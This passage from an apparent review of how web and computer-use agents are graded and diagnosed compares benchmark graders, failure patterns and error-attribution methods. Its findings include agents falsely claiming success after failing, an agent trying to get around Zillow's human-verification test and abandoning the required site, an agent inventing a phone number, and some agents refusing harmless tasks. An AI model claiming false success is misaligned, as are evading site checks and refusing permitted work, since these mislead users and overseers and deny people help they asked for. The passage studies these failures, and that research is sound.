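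Sun and colleagues looked for both false passes and false failures. They ran their grader, VeriCUA, on 814 recorded runs from AndroidWorld, OSWorld and WebArena, and it contradicted the benchmark's verdict on 81. A model from a different family then judged those 81 runs without seeing either verdict. Its judgment agreed with VeriCUA on 51 runs and with the benchmark on 20, and was inconclusive on the other ten.

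The 51 suspected errors are about 6% of all verdicts, and 37 of them were on OSWorld. However, all the judges in this audit were language models. Another model gave a definite answer on 51 of the 81 runs and supported VeriCUA on only 34 of those. The method also can't find errors that VeriCUA shares with the benchmark.

### Grading three benchmarks again with the Universal Verifier

Rosset and colleagues used the Universal Verifier to grade runs by two agents on three benchmarks and compared its outcome verdicts with those of each benchmark's native grader. One agent was their small model Fara-7B, and the other ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.

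| Benchmark and agent | Runs | Native grader | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-5 | 593 | 90.6% | 71.0% |
| WebVoyager, Fara-7B | 594 | 74.6% | 37.9% |
| Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 | 276 | 62.0% | 48.6% |
| Online-Mind2Web, Fara-7B | 298 | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| WebTailBench, GPT-5 | 597 | 62.5% | 39.9% |
| WebTailBench, Fara-7B | 599 | 39.6% | 23.2% |

Every score fell, by between 13 and 37 percentage points. On WebVoyager, nearly all the disagreements were over runs that the native grader passed and the Universal Verifier failed. The native grader passed about 72% of the GPT-5 runs that the Universal Verifier failed, but failed only 2% of the runs that the verifier passed.

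On Online-Mind2Web, the Universal Verifier failed about 70 GPT-5 runs that WebJudge, the native grader, had passed, and passed about 32 that WebJudge had failed. The two graders disagreed on 37% of the runs, so the 13-point drop understates how much they differ.

These figures don't show how many of the original verdicts were wrong, because they compare one grader with another. The Universal Verifier makes mistakes too. If its error rates on GPT-5's Online-Mind2Web runs were the same as on Fara-7B's (an FNR of 31% and an FPR of 8%), GPT-5's true success rate there would be

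(0.486 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.31 − 0.08) = 0.67

or 67%, which is higher than the 62.0% from WebJudge. The same correction on WebVoyager gives 103%, which is impossible, so the verifier's error rates must have been different there. They came from a weaker agent with only 17 successes.

Human labels give some support to the lower score for Fara-7B on Online-Mind2Web. Before the annotators saw the Universal Verifier's verdicts, their labels gave Fara-7B a success rate of 27%, closer to WebJudge's 32.2% than to the verifier's 15.8%. Their later labels gave a rate of about 16%, which matches the verifier's.

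Independent evidence also suggests that reported WebVoyager scores are too high. Akkil and colleagues measured a much lower success rate for Operator on their revised version of the benchmark than OpenAI had reported on the original.

Different definitions of success probably explain part of the drop, because the outcome score fails an agent when a website blocks it and the process score doesn't. GPT-5 passed 64.9% of its runs on Online-Mind2Web and 63.5% on WebTailBench by process score, within three points of the native graders' figures. But the native graders and the process score often passed different runs (kappa 0.30 and 0.40), so the native graders weren't simply measuring process.

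### Were AgentRewardBench's experts wrong?

Rosset and colleagues audited human labels in the same way. They randomly sampled 30 AgentRewardBench runs that the experts had labelled successful and in which the agent had stopped within its step limit. Their own expert rejected eight of them.

The 27% reported as a false positive rate is the share of passes that were rejected, not the share of failures that were passed. With only 30 runs, its 95% confidence interval is about 14% to 44%.

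The one example described looks like a plain mistake. The task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent opened one with a phone screenshot. The experts may have missed the difference or read "desktop" loosely, but the instruction seems clear.

Some of the other seven may reflect a stricter standard. AgentRewardBench's experts judged side effects separately from success, while under Rosset and colleagues' rules a side effect usually makes the run a failure. An agent that bought the right product but also added something else could therefore pass under the first standard and fail under the second, even if neither annotator missed anything.

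The re-check also relied on one person, who looked only at passes and so could only lower the number of successes. A fairer test would give several new annotators a mix of passes and failures, without the original labels, and have them apply both sets of rules. Disagreements with the original labels under Lù and colleagues' rules would probably be mistakes, while those that appeared only under the stricter rules would come from the difference in standards.

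The answer affects the estimated false negative rate of the benchmarks' scripts. By the experts' labels, the scripts wrongly failed 130 of 295 successes, or 44%. If 27% of those successes were really failures, about 79 labels would change. In the case most favourable to the scripts, where they had failed all 79, their false negative rate would still be 51 of 216, or 24%.

### Repairing the checks in WebArena

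In *WebArena Verified*, El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) audited all 812 WebArena tasks and fixed the faults they found. They clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected checks that didn't match the task. They also replaced simple text matching with comparisons that account for the answer's type, so the same date or price can match in different formats. For tasks that change something on a site, the new checks verify the change on the server.

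Agents now have to answer in a fixed format that states what kind of action they took, whether they succeeded, and any results. ServiceNow's *Data Schema Changes*, part of the benchmark's documentation, explains why, using a task that originally required the "full address" of every US international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls. Agents had given the address in different ways, so the new version requires the name, state and zip code.

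In the same example, one agent gave a long address for Buffalo's airport and said it was the only one in range. A better format would not have made this answer correct, because the new reference answer also includes Niagara Falls International Airport.

Some of the repairs make the checks stricter. Originally, an agent that had to navigate to a page could pass by running out of steps on the right page without recognising that it had arrived. It could also pass if it mistook the task for a question, went to the right page and failed to find an answer. The agent now has to report that it navigated and that it succeeded, so neither run would pass.

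El hattami and colleagues report that the repairs reduced false negatives by about 11% for the one agent they tested. If this means 11% of the false negatives disappeared, most remained. Results from one agent also don't show how the repairs would change a leaderboard, since agents differ in how often they have trouble with answer formats.

The new checks use the agent's answer and the recorded network traffic. According to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, this lets researchers regrade a stored run without a working copy of the website. If someone finds another faulty check, they can correct it and rescore old runs instead of repeating them.

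The designers also selected 137 difficult tasks as a smaller benchmark, which cuts the cost of a test by 83%.

Repaired benchmarks can still lose tasks or issue disputed verdicts. *Web$hell* (2026), a system that gives agents access to the web, left out 23 tasks from WebArena-Verified, which runs on self-hosted sites, because its team could not download the Wikipedia data. XLANG, the group that maintains OSWorld-Verified, addressed more than 300 issues in the original benchmark, but Dong and colleagues still judged ten of the 57 failures recorded on the repaired version to be wrong.

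### Why scripts reject good work and language models accept bad work

A script checks for success in the form its author expected, such as a particular phrase, web address or database entry. It rejects valid answers in other forms, but a failed run is unlikely to produce the expected result by accident. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, say the two main weaknesses of hand-written checks are that they take work to write and that they handle tasks with several valid solutions poorly.

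A language model can recognise that an unexpected answer or route is valid, so it rejects fewer good runs for being unusual. But to reject a bad run, it has to detect the error, which may be only a wrong date or a missing click on "Submit".

AgentRewardBench shows both tendencies, since its scripts missed far more successes than the GPT-4o grader did but passed far fewer failures.

But the pattern depends on how the script works. WorkArena's scripts check specific records and fields in its business software, which leaves less room for different wording. Lù and colleagues found no runs that these scripts wrongly passed, and Dong and colleagues found none that they wrongly failed. On AssistantBench, by contrast, the experts judged only 25% of the runs that the script passed to be successes, though this figure probably comes from very few passes. The benchmark gives credit for words shared with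 the reference answer, so a partly correct answer can score points.

Language-model graders can also be too strict. In its designers' check, WebJudge had a higher false-negative rate (successful runs it failed) than false-positive rate (failed runs it passed), and the Universal Verifier shows the same pattern. These graders are instructed to demand evidence for each requirement, so they may fail a successful run when the screenshots don't show enough.

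Scripts can be more lenient than model graders. In Sun and colleagues' tests on AndroidWorld, scripts written by a language model wrongly passed slightly more failed runs than a model that judged runs from the last screenshot alone, and wrongly failed about half as many successful ones.

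## What recorded runs show about how agents fail

Even a correct verdict of failure doesn't show what went wrong, but the trace of the run often does.

The ClawBench traces come from models that were current in early 2026, so they are only a rough guide to how newer agents fail. Some of the patterns may also come from the OpenClaw harness, since Sonnet 4.6 did much better on the same tasks when Zhang and colleagues switched to a different harness.

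### Do failed runs take longer?

A tool call is a single command from the model to the browser, such as a click. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 120 tool calls in failed runs and 64 in successful ones. For Gemini 3 Flash, the medians were 74 and 45. They conclude that many agents failed after many unproductive retries, not because they explored too little.

However, these medians cover only runs that "actually started", and including the rest seems to reverse the result for Sonnet 4.6. Its median over all 153 runs was 61 calls, so at least 77 runs had 61 calls or fewer. The median for its 51 successful runs was 64, so at most 25 of them had 61 or fewer. That leaves at least 52 of its 102 failed runs with 61 or fewer. If both figures count calls in the same way, the median for all its failed runs was therefore at most 61.

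Running time also seems to be a poor sign of failure. Failed runs were shorter than successful ones for four of the eight models and longer for the other four. Sonnet 4.6's failed runs, for example, took a median of 540 seconds, while its successful runs took 698.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, studied the same question with 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on 500 software problems. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But on problems that some agents solved and others didn't, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for the failed runs.

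The two results are compatible because hard problems take more steps and cause more failures. An agent's failed runs can therefore be longer even if the extra steps did no harm. The comparison within problems is also confounded, because the agents that solve a given problem tend to be the stronger ones, and they may work more thoroughly. In either case, cutting off every long run would lose some successes.

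### Low scores with different causes

The software also records why each run ended. Three of the ClawBench models show very different patterns:

| Model | Success rate | Common ending | Runs, of 153 | Median tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | The agent ended the run itself | 85 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | No action for five minutes | 131 | 16 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 30-minute time limit | 69 | 61 |

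GPT-5.4 often gave up almost immediately. In at least half of its runs, the recording contains no web requests, so either the agent never opened a website or the recording didn't capture its requests. Zhang and colleagues mention that some agents refused harmless tasks for safety reasons, but they don't count how often GPT-5.4 did so. The harness may be part of the cause, since GPT-5.4 did much better with the other harness.

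Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite usually reached the website and then stopped acting. Its median failed run lasted 454 seconds, but the software normally spent the last 300 waiting for another action, so the model was active for only about two and a half minutes.

GLM-5 kept working until it ran out of time. Some of these runs may have gone well, because Zhang and colleagues designed sessions on tasks behind a payment wall to run until the time limit.

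Models can also fail the same task in different ways. One task was to create a poll on the scheduling site Doodle with four possible times for a one-hour meeting. Qwen 3.5 succeeded in 40 turns (a turn is one reply from the model). GPT-5.4 couldn't select times on the calendar, tried about a dozen workarounds in JavaScript, and quit after 47 turns. Gemini 3 Flash kept sending a badly formed command and got the same error in 125 of its 163 turns. It repeatedly added the word "Inner" to the name of a page element but never corrected the part that was wrong.

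These failures call for different fixes. A longer time limit might help GLM-5, but it would do nothing for GPT-5.4.

### Stopping at the final confirmation

Zhang and colleagues also recorded the furthest stage each of the 1,224 runs reached. For six of the eight models, many failed runs reached the final confirmation but never sent the request that would complete the task. The paper calls this "last-mile hesitation".

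The traces show where these agents stopped, but "hesitation" is only one possible reason. A run can also end at this stage because time runs out, the site asks for a phone code, or the blocker fires too early, as it probably did at Soko Glam.

Zhang and colleagues also found that final actions, such as pressing "Place Order", made up a smaller share of tool calls in failed runs. This is weak evidence of hesitation, because an agent that never presses the button will usually fail. The shares of ordinary actions differed less. For Sonnet 4.6, clicks made up 25% of tool calls in successful runs and 20% in failed ones, while typing made up 15% and 16%.

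### Site defences and agent errors

To find out more about why runs failed, Zhang and colleagues read the traces of 26 failed Sonnet 4.6 runs and gave each one or more labels:

| Failure mode | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-bot barrier | 8 | A hidden check on Zotero rejected the automated browser |
| Stopped before submitting | 7 | The agent left an AutoTrader listing half finished |
| Stuck at login or sign-up | 5 | On Instacart, the agent entered an email address and got no further |
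| Wrong version of a product | 4 | The agent chose one box of 20 nuggets on DoorDash |
| Loop on a changing page | 3 | The trace of an Airbnb run has 1,204 actions |
| Invented details | 2 | The agent made up a phone number on Make-A-Wish |

If the labels are right, the websites caused the eight anti-bot failures and the agent caused 16 others. Either could have caused the five runs to get stuck at login or sign-up.

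Some of the labels are doubtful, though. The seven early stops include the Soko Glam run. The grader passed the Make-A-Wish run, so it shouldn't be in a table of failures. The sample is also small. Even if the 26 runs were a random sample of Sonnet 4.6's failures, the true share involving an anti-bot barrier could be from about 17% to 50%.

It is also hard to separate the site's part in a failure from the agent's. In one run, GLM-5 had to apply for an apartment on Zillow, which showed a "Press & Hold" test to check that the user was human. The agent recognised the test and tried several ways around it. It then went to another rental site, typed a search and stopped. Zillow's defences blocked the agent, but the agent also ignored the instruction to use Zillow. Other agents switched sites as well, for example from Uber Eats to SkipTheDishes.

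The harness may make such barriers more likely. A person had completed each ClawBench task in the same recording environment, so the sites did not block everyone who used it. The agents' keystrokes were 3 to 16 milliseconds apart, compared with 191 to 271 for people, and the agents produced no mouse movement. Websites could use either sign to detect a bot, but the traces don't show whether they did. If they did, developers would need to change how the harness types and moves the mouse, and a better language model might not help.

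*WebFovea* (2026), which describes an agent that works from screenshots, attributes an even larger share of the agent's failures to outside causes. The agent answered about 55 of 100 live-site tasks correctly in at least one run. Sixteen sites were unreachable from the researchers' network, and 13 reference answers were out of date or used a different definition, such as global warming potential over 20 years instead of 100. The paper attributes failures on only about seven tasks to missing abilities or wrong decisions by the agent. But these counts use the best result for each task across all runs, so they leave out any mistake that the agent avoided at least once.

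### The DoorDash order, turn by turn

In the DoorDash run, Sonnet 4.6 searched for McDonald's at turn 45, switched to the lunch and dinner menu at turn 56, and added the Big Mac at turn 74. At turn 92, it chose "20 Chicken McNuggets (Serves 2)" for CA$18.99.

At turn 110, the agent wrote "Both items are correct." It clicked "Continue" and reached the checkout page at turn 128. The run ended two turns later, before the agent had placed the order.

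Different layers of the recording reveal different faults:

| Fault | When | Layer that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| One box of 20 nuggets where the grader expected two of 10 | Turn 92 | Browser actions and screenshots, compared with the human run |
| Claim that both items were correct | Turn 110 | Agent's messages, checked against the screenshots |
| Fastest delivery not selected | After turn 128 | Browser actions and screenshots |
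| Request without a cart identifier | End of run | Network traffic |

Zhang and colleagues call the run a case of "false completion", in which an agent believes it has finished when it hasn't, but the quotation doesn't quite support this. The agent was describing the cart, not the order, and whether its statement was true depends on which of the two published instructions it received.

The missing cart identifier is good evidence that no order went through, but it may not be the agent's mistake, because the agent clicks and types while the website's own code writes the requests. This request was called "dropoffOptions", which suggests that the page was loading the delivery choices rather than placing an order. If the blocker treated it as the order and ended the run, the agent could not have chosen the fastest delivery. The paper doesn't say why the run ended, although the software records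 a reason for every run.

### Agents that claim success after failing

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured false claims of success on a much larger scale. Its main data come from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks such as changing a flight or returning an order. A program checks whether the final state matches the one the task requires, so an agent can't pass just by claiming success. Of 9,876 runs by eight models, 1,730 failed.

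Advani then searched the agent's last message in each failed run for set phrases. Phrases such as "successfully" and "has been" counted as claims of success. "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a person counted as an admission of failure.

| Last message | Label | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claims success only | False success | 616 (35.6%) |
| Admits failure only | Honest failure | 753 (43.5%) |
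| Both or neither | Ambiguous | 361 (20.9%) |

This method is crude, since "has been" also appears in "your request has been denied". Advani found that the labels still matched human judgments on 91.5% of 200 runs (kappa 0.86), but that sample left out the ambiguous runs, which are harder to judge.

GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failed runs, the two Claude models in about 30% to 35%, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. In its written reasoning, Qwen tended to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. These are shares of failed runs, so a model that rarely fails could have a high rate and still mislead few users. In about 6% of all 9,876 runs, the agent failed but claimed success.

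False claims of success also varied by type of task. Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but in only 3% of failed telecom runs. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check whether the agent's fix worked, which may discourage false claims. But telecom is the only group of tasks with this check, so some other difference could explain the low rate.

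In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated personal apps, the agent records its own status as "success" or "fail", so Advani didn't have to interpret any text. Of the failed runs with a recorded status, the agent had recorded "success" in 75.8%. According to the published counts, these agents declared success 2,014 times and were wrong 1,425 times (71%). The models were much older, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, so newer ones may do better.

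Language models were poor at catching false successes on tau2-bench. The best of five models rated a false success as more likely to have failed than a true one only 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Hiding the agent's last message slightly helped four of the five models. A simple classifier based on word patterns reached about 83% on new tasks. It did much worse when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, so a developer would need labelled runs from the same kind of task.

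Advani didn't test web agents. Gan and colleagues provide a little evidence about them in a review of GPT-5.5 on WebArena tasks, where the agent kept notes on its progress. In seven of 102 failed runs, the agent recorded its progress as 100%. This rate is much lower than Advani's, but working notes differ from a final message to a user, and many runs had no usable progress figure.

The reviewers also measured actual progress in 40 failed runs in which the agent had used up all its actions. At their furthest point, the agents had completed an average of 56% of the task's requirements, and none had completed them all.

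### Where 122 failures began

Dong and colleagues set aside the benchmarks' wrong verdicts and the unclear cases, which left 122 genuine failures. They classified each run by the earliest failure that made it unsuccessful, even if a later symptom was more obvious. For example, if an agent misreads a date and then spends 20 steps looking for a hotel room on the wrong day, the misreading is the cause.

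| Tier | Failures | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 43 (35.2%) | Repeating a plan that doesn't work (20), not following the instruction (18), relying on a feature that doesn't exist (5) |
| Execution | 17 (13.9%) | Choosing the wrong control or position (9), invalid command (6), losing earlier information (2) |
| Verification | 48 (39.3%) | Repeating an action that has no effect (36), stopping too soon (8), missed or incorrect check (4) |
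| Other | 6 (4.9%) | – |
| Ambiguous | 8 (6.6%) | – |

In one run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results".

Repetition counts as a planning failure if the agent can't come up with another approach, and as a verification failure if it has a workable plan but doesn't notice that an action did nothing. This distinction is subtle in a trace. The two language models that labelled the runs agreed only moderately on the diagnoses (kappa 0.41), and people didn't check every run. Moving just three runs from verification to planning would make planning the largest tier. Combining the two kinds of repetition is safer, and together they account for 56 of the 122 failures (46%).

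Gan and colleagues found a similar share with a newer model. They looked for the first error that materially reduced the agent's chance of finishing within its remaining actions. In 32 of GPT-5.5's 102 failures, that error was scrolling up and down without finding anything new or changing its approach. In another 12, the agent repeated actions or searches, or moved back and forth between pages. Together, these two groups account for 43% of the failures. The agent answered too soon in 13 runs and left a form or edit incomplete in eight.

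Loops were much rarer in the ClawBench sample, at three of 26 runs, which may be partly because its designers chose different categories. If an agent repeatedly clicks the same login button, they could label the run "stuck at login", while Dong and colleagues would probably call it repetition. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

The DoorDash run shows how much a diagnosis can depend on facts outside the agent's control. If the task required two boxes of nuggets, the earliest failure was at turn 92, when the agent didn't follow the instruction. If one box was right and the agent stopped by itself, the failure was stopping too early, at the checkout page. If the blocker ended the run, the benchmark caused the failure.

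Finding a loop in a failed run also doesn't prove that the loop caused the failure. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, found that agents retried the same failed tool after about 47% of errors, whether or not the run succeeded. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Gan and colleagues counted loops in successful runs, so their figures can't show whether loops are more common in failures. Even if they are, an agent may loop because it is already lost, and breaking the loop might not help it finish. To test whether a step caused a failure, researchers would have to change that step and let the agent continue from there.

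## Tests of whether a grader can find the step that went wrong

Several research groups have tested whether a language model can name the step that made a run fail. They give the model the trace of a failed run, ask for a step number, and compare the answer with the step people chose. Most of the runs come from teams of agents answering research questions, from simulated customer service, or from desktop software, so only some involve websites.

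### What counts as the decisive step

A run can contain several mistakes, and some do no lasting harm. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, therefore define the decisive error by what would happen if someone corrected it. Take a failed run, replace the wrong action at step t with a correct one, and let the later steps change in response. The decisive error step is

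t* = the smallest t for which the corrected run succeeds

An agent's mistake often becomes visible only in later steps. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which the agent clicked on the wrong thing at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page. It then tried to recover over the next steps and went off course again. A grader that looks for the most obviously wrong step may pick one of the failed recoveries, but a developer needs to know about step 12. The paper calls this problem "downstream contamination".

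Exact scoring counts an answer only if it matches the labelled step, while tolerant scoring also accepts answers within a few steps of the label. An answer that is three steps off still helps someone reading a 100-step trace. But in a ten-step run, a grader that always named step 5 would never be more than five steps off, so the tolerance has to suit the length of the run.

### Who&When, the starting point

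Zhang, Yin and colleagues built the first test set for this task, Who&When, from 184 failed runs by systems in which several agents take turns. The agents had to answer questions that require research, such as searching the web or reading files. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 of the runs. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted system of five agents, one of which operates a web browser. Runs by the algorithm-assembled teams average 8.7 steps, while Magentic-One's average 51.6, with a maximum of 130.

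Three experts divided the runs among themselves and marked every label they were unsure of, about 15% to 30% of each expert's labels. They discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, then checked one another's work. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run. The experts read logs and visited the websites the agents had used, but did not correct a step and run the system again.

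Zhang, Yin and colleagues then tried three ways of asking a language model for the decisive step. In the first, the model read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake. In the third, a binary search, it decided which half of the log contained the mistake, then split that half again until one step was left. If the model chose the wrong half early in this search, it could no longer find the right step.

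The best method found the exact step in 14.2% of cases, and in only 8.8% on the hand-crafted system. Naming the responsible agent was easier, and the best result was 53.5%. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) later found that always naming the first step would have been right on 15.9% of the machine-generated runs.

### Better methods and better models

Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, try to separate the step that introduced an error from the steps that merely passed it on. Their method has four stages:

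1. A language model writes down how the task should be done, without seeing the intermediate steps of the run. It then summarises the run and picks out steps that look suspicious.
2. It labels the connections between those steps. One step may build on another, correct it or have no influence on it. Steps whose effects never reach the final answer drop out.
3. For up to three remaining steps, it judges whether a correction would have led to the right answer, and chooses the earliest step that qualifies.
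4. It compares this step with its neighbours, up to two steps away on either side, and switches if one of them is a better candidate.

The model writes its expectations before it reads the steps because an early error can make later steps look reasonable. For example, if an agent has the wrong year, searching for events in that year is a sensible next step. The check in the third stage is only a prediction, since nobody reruns the task.

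In June 2026, FALAT found the exact step in 46.0% of the machine-generated runs and 29.1% of the hand-crafted ones. These are its best results across three language models, and each came from a different model. On the hand-crafted runs, at most 53.4% of its answers were within five steps of the labeled one.

Language models have also improved at this task without any special method. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models the 126 machine-generated runs and simply told them to read the whole log and name the step that went wrong. GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 45.2%, but its lead over the next three models was too small to rank the four. In a separate check, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0% over repeated attempts. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 14.8% when Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used the same approach. On these short runs, a newer model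 with one plain prompt does about as well as FALAT's four stages with the models Rafi and colleagues used.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' own method, SOAP (October 2026), doesn't ask a model for its opinion. It feeds the run through a small open model and reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Most steps even in failed runs are ordinary, so a collection of failed runs shows what activations for ordinary steps look like. A step that fits this pattern poorly gets a high error score, S. SOAP then uses the model's attention weights, which indicate how much a later step draws on an earlier one, to pass some of the suspicion back:

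final score of step i = S_i + γ × (weighted average of S over later steps)

Later steps that depend more on step i get larger weights. The number γ, from 0 to 1, sets how much this second part counts.

SOAP found the exact step in 30 of 63 machine-generated runs (47.6%) and 10 of 29 hand-crafted ones (34.5%). Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested it on half of each set. With so few hand-crafted runs, the true rate for that set could be from about 20% to 53%. They say the method needs no step labels for training, but they used labels on another fifth of the runs to choose γ and other settings.

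Passing suspicion back from later steps to earlier ones raised the score on machine-generated runs from 39.2% to 47.6%, but on hand-crafted runs only from 33.3% to 34.5%. The smaller gain is surprising because the hand-crafted runs are longer, so an early mistake can affect more later steps.

RecordRoute (November 2026) uses a still simpler method. It learns from labelled failures which words and strings of characters tend to appear in the decisive step, and uses them to rank the steps of a new run. It picked the labelled step in 37.5% of the 126 machine-generated runs. That step was among its top three candidates in 77.8%, although always listing the first three steps would have included it in 51.6%.

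| Method | Machine-generated runs | Hand-crafted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first step | 15.9% | – |
| RecordRoute | 37.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5, one prompt | 45.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, one prompt | 45.2–50.0% | – |
| FALAT | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| SOAP, on half of the runs | 47.6% | 34.5% |

The last four rows differ too little to be ranked. Even the best of these graders picks the wrong step in about half of short runs and about two-thirds of long ones.

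### Checking each step against written constraints

*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) breaks the diagnosis into many small checks. Its system, AgentRx, first writes constraints, statements that should hold if the agent is working correctly. Some constraints apply to the whole run and come from the descriptions of the agent's tools and any written policy the agent must follow. AgentRx adds others at each step, based on what has happened so far.

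Each constraint has a condition for when it applies and a test that the step must pass. In one customer-service run, the agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a constraint requiring the number to match the tool's response, counted the available options there, and found that the agent was wrong. A program can run tests like this one, and a language model handles those that require interpretation.

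AgentRx logs the violations with the evidence for each. A language model then reads the log, the run and a checklist of nine failure categories. It chooses the first step whose violation is enough to explain the failure, and can overrule a violation that seems mistaken.

The target is the first failure from which the agent never recovered. Annotators spent 62.5 hours labeling it in 170 failed runs, marking every failure in a run before choosing the target. Misreading a tool's output was the most common category, with 52 runs. On a sample of 30 runs, pairs of annotators agreed with an average kappa of 0.89, though this seems to measure agreement on the category, not the step.

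The table shows how often GPT-5 found the exact step that went wrong, first given only the run and the list of categories, then also given the violations and the checklist.

| Source of runs | Runs | Median steps | Model alone | With violations and checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench, simulated retail service | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 39.3% |
| Flash, cloud-service incidents | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 80.2% |
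| Magentic-One, web and file tasks | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 35.6% |
| Mixed runs from two earlier datasets | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

Over all 170 runs, the violations and checklist raised accuracy from about 49% to 54%. The 75% average improvement that Barke and colleagues report is a relative gain over an adapted version of the Who&When method, which did much worse than GPT-5 with their own prompt. They also quote the best of several settings for each source, which on Flash used the checklist without any violations.

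The gain was smallest on Flash and Magentic-One, the sources with the shortest and longest runs. Flash runs are so short that there is little to search. On Magentic-One, the source closest to web tasks, the answers were still about 12 steps from the labelled step on average, compared with 22 for the model alone. The cheaper version of the method, which writes all its constraints at once, raises the cost of a diagnosis from about 5 cents to 18 cents.

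A real violation can also lead a grader to the wrong step. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent assumed that a PDF had downloaded when it hadn't, and based the rest of its plan on that assumption. A safety filter blocked the run much later, at step 51. AgentRx focused on the block, because it was a clear violation, and missed the false assumption that had caused the failure.

### Labelling every step by subgoal and progress

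The number of the step that went wrong gives no information about the rest of the run. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels for every step of runs on 305 desktop tasks, 67,264 labels in total. The tasks are long and often involve several programs. A language model divided each task into an average of about nine subgoals, and people checked and corrected the list. The paper includes only tasks in which each subgoal depends on earlier ones.

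For each step, an annotator answered up to four questions:

1. Which subgoal is the agent working on?
2. Is that subgoal feasible on this computer?
3. If so, does the step make progress towards it?
4. Does the step complete it?

A more experienced reviewer labelled the same run without seeing the annotator's labels. The software then highlighted the differences, and the annotator revised the labels using the reviewer's feedback. Each task took an annotator 5 to 20 hours, depending on its length.

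Kappa between the annotators' labels and the reviewers' initial labels was 0.987 for the subgoal, 0.847 for feasibility, 0.869 for progress and 0.940 for completion. If this comparison used the annotators' revised labels, the figures overstate how well two people working independently would agree. Even so, these narrow questions are easier to agree on than the process scores in CUAVerifierBench, where kappa between people was at most 0.45.

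Wang and colleagues then had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models label the same steps. They scored each question with macro-F1. F1 combines precision with the share of true cases that the grader finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × share found / (precision + share found)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. Later questions are scored only on steps where the grader answered the earlier ones correctly. The table compares the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the reviewers.

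| What the grader judged | Reviewers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Step: subgoal | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Step: feasibility | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Step: progress | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Step: completion | 97.6 | 94.3 |
| Subgoal: completed by the end or not | 95.6 | 94.1 |
| Task: share of subgoals completed | 96.0 | 93.0 |

In the last two rows, the subgoal score is the percentage of subgoals whose final status the grader got right. The task score is 100 minus the grader's average error, in percentage points, when estimating how much of a task the agent had completed. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were off by seven points on average.

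The model was therefore nearly as good as a person at telling which subgoals the agent had completed. A developer could use its labels to find the stage where a run got stuck, for about 82 cents per run. The model was much worse at judging whether a particular step had helped, which is closer to finding where the run went wrong. An agent can also complete one subgoal in a way that makes a later one fail, so the cause may be in an earlier stage than the one where it got stuck.

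Judgments of feasibility were the weakest. People labelled 15.3% of subgoals infeasible, while GPT-5.6 Sol labelled only 5.1% that way. Turning off its reasoning raised this to 9.7%. Feasibility can be hard for people to judge too, since a menu option that seems to be missing may be in a submenu that nobody has opened yet.

Step labels can reveal problems that don't show up in a final verdict. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. Wang and colleagues also found that only 39% of clicks by the open model MiniMax M3 advanced the subgoal, compared with 92.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. These percentages come from GPT-5.6 Sol's progress labels, which are among its least reliable. Grading errors could explain a gap of a few points but are unlikely to explain one this large.

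### Can a grader score well without diagnosing anything?

Labelling natural failures is slow, so some researchers cause failures deliberately. Who&When Pro, a much larger successor to Who&When, adds an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step to make it err, then lets the run continue. The designers know which step they changed, so nobody has to search for it. But the added instruction may leave clues to which step was changed that have nothing to do with why the run failed.

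*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) looked for such clues with a simple classifier based on word counts. The classifier scored each step without seeing the task or any other step. On 311 Who&When Pro runs by an agent that plays text games, it picked the right step every time. On 3,276 runs by a second agent, it was right 95.2% of the time. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found 58.8% of the errors in the text-game runs.

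In one of these runs, the agent says a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step shows that the book isn't there. A reader has to compare the two steps to know that the statement is false. The classifier found the error without being given the earlier step, so a high score on this test doesn't show that a grader made the comparison.

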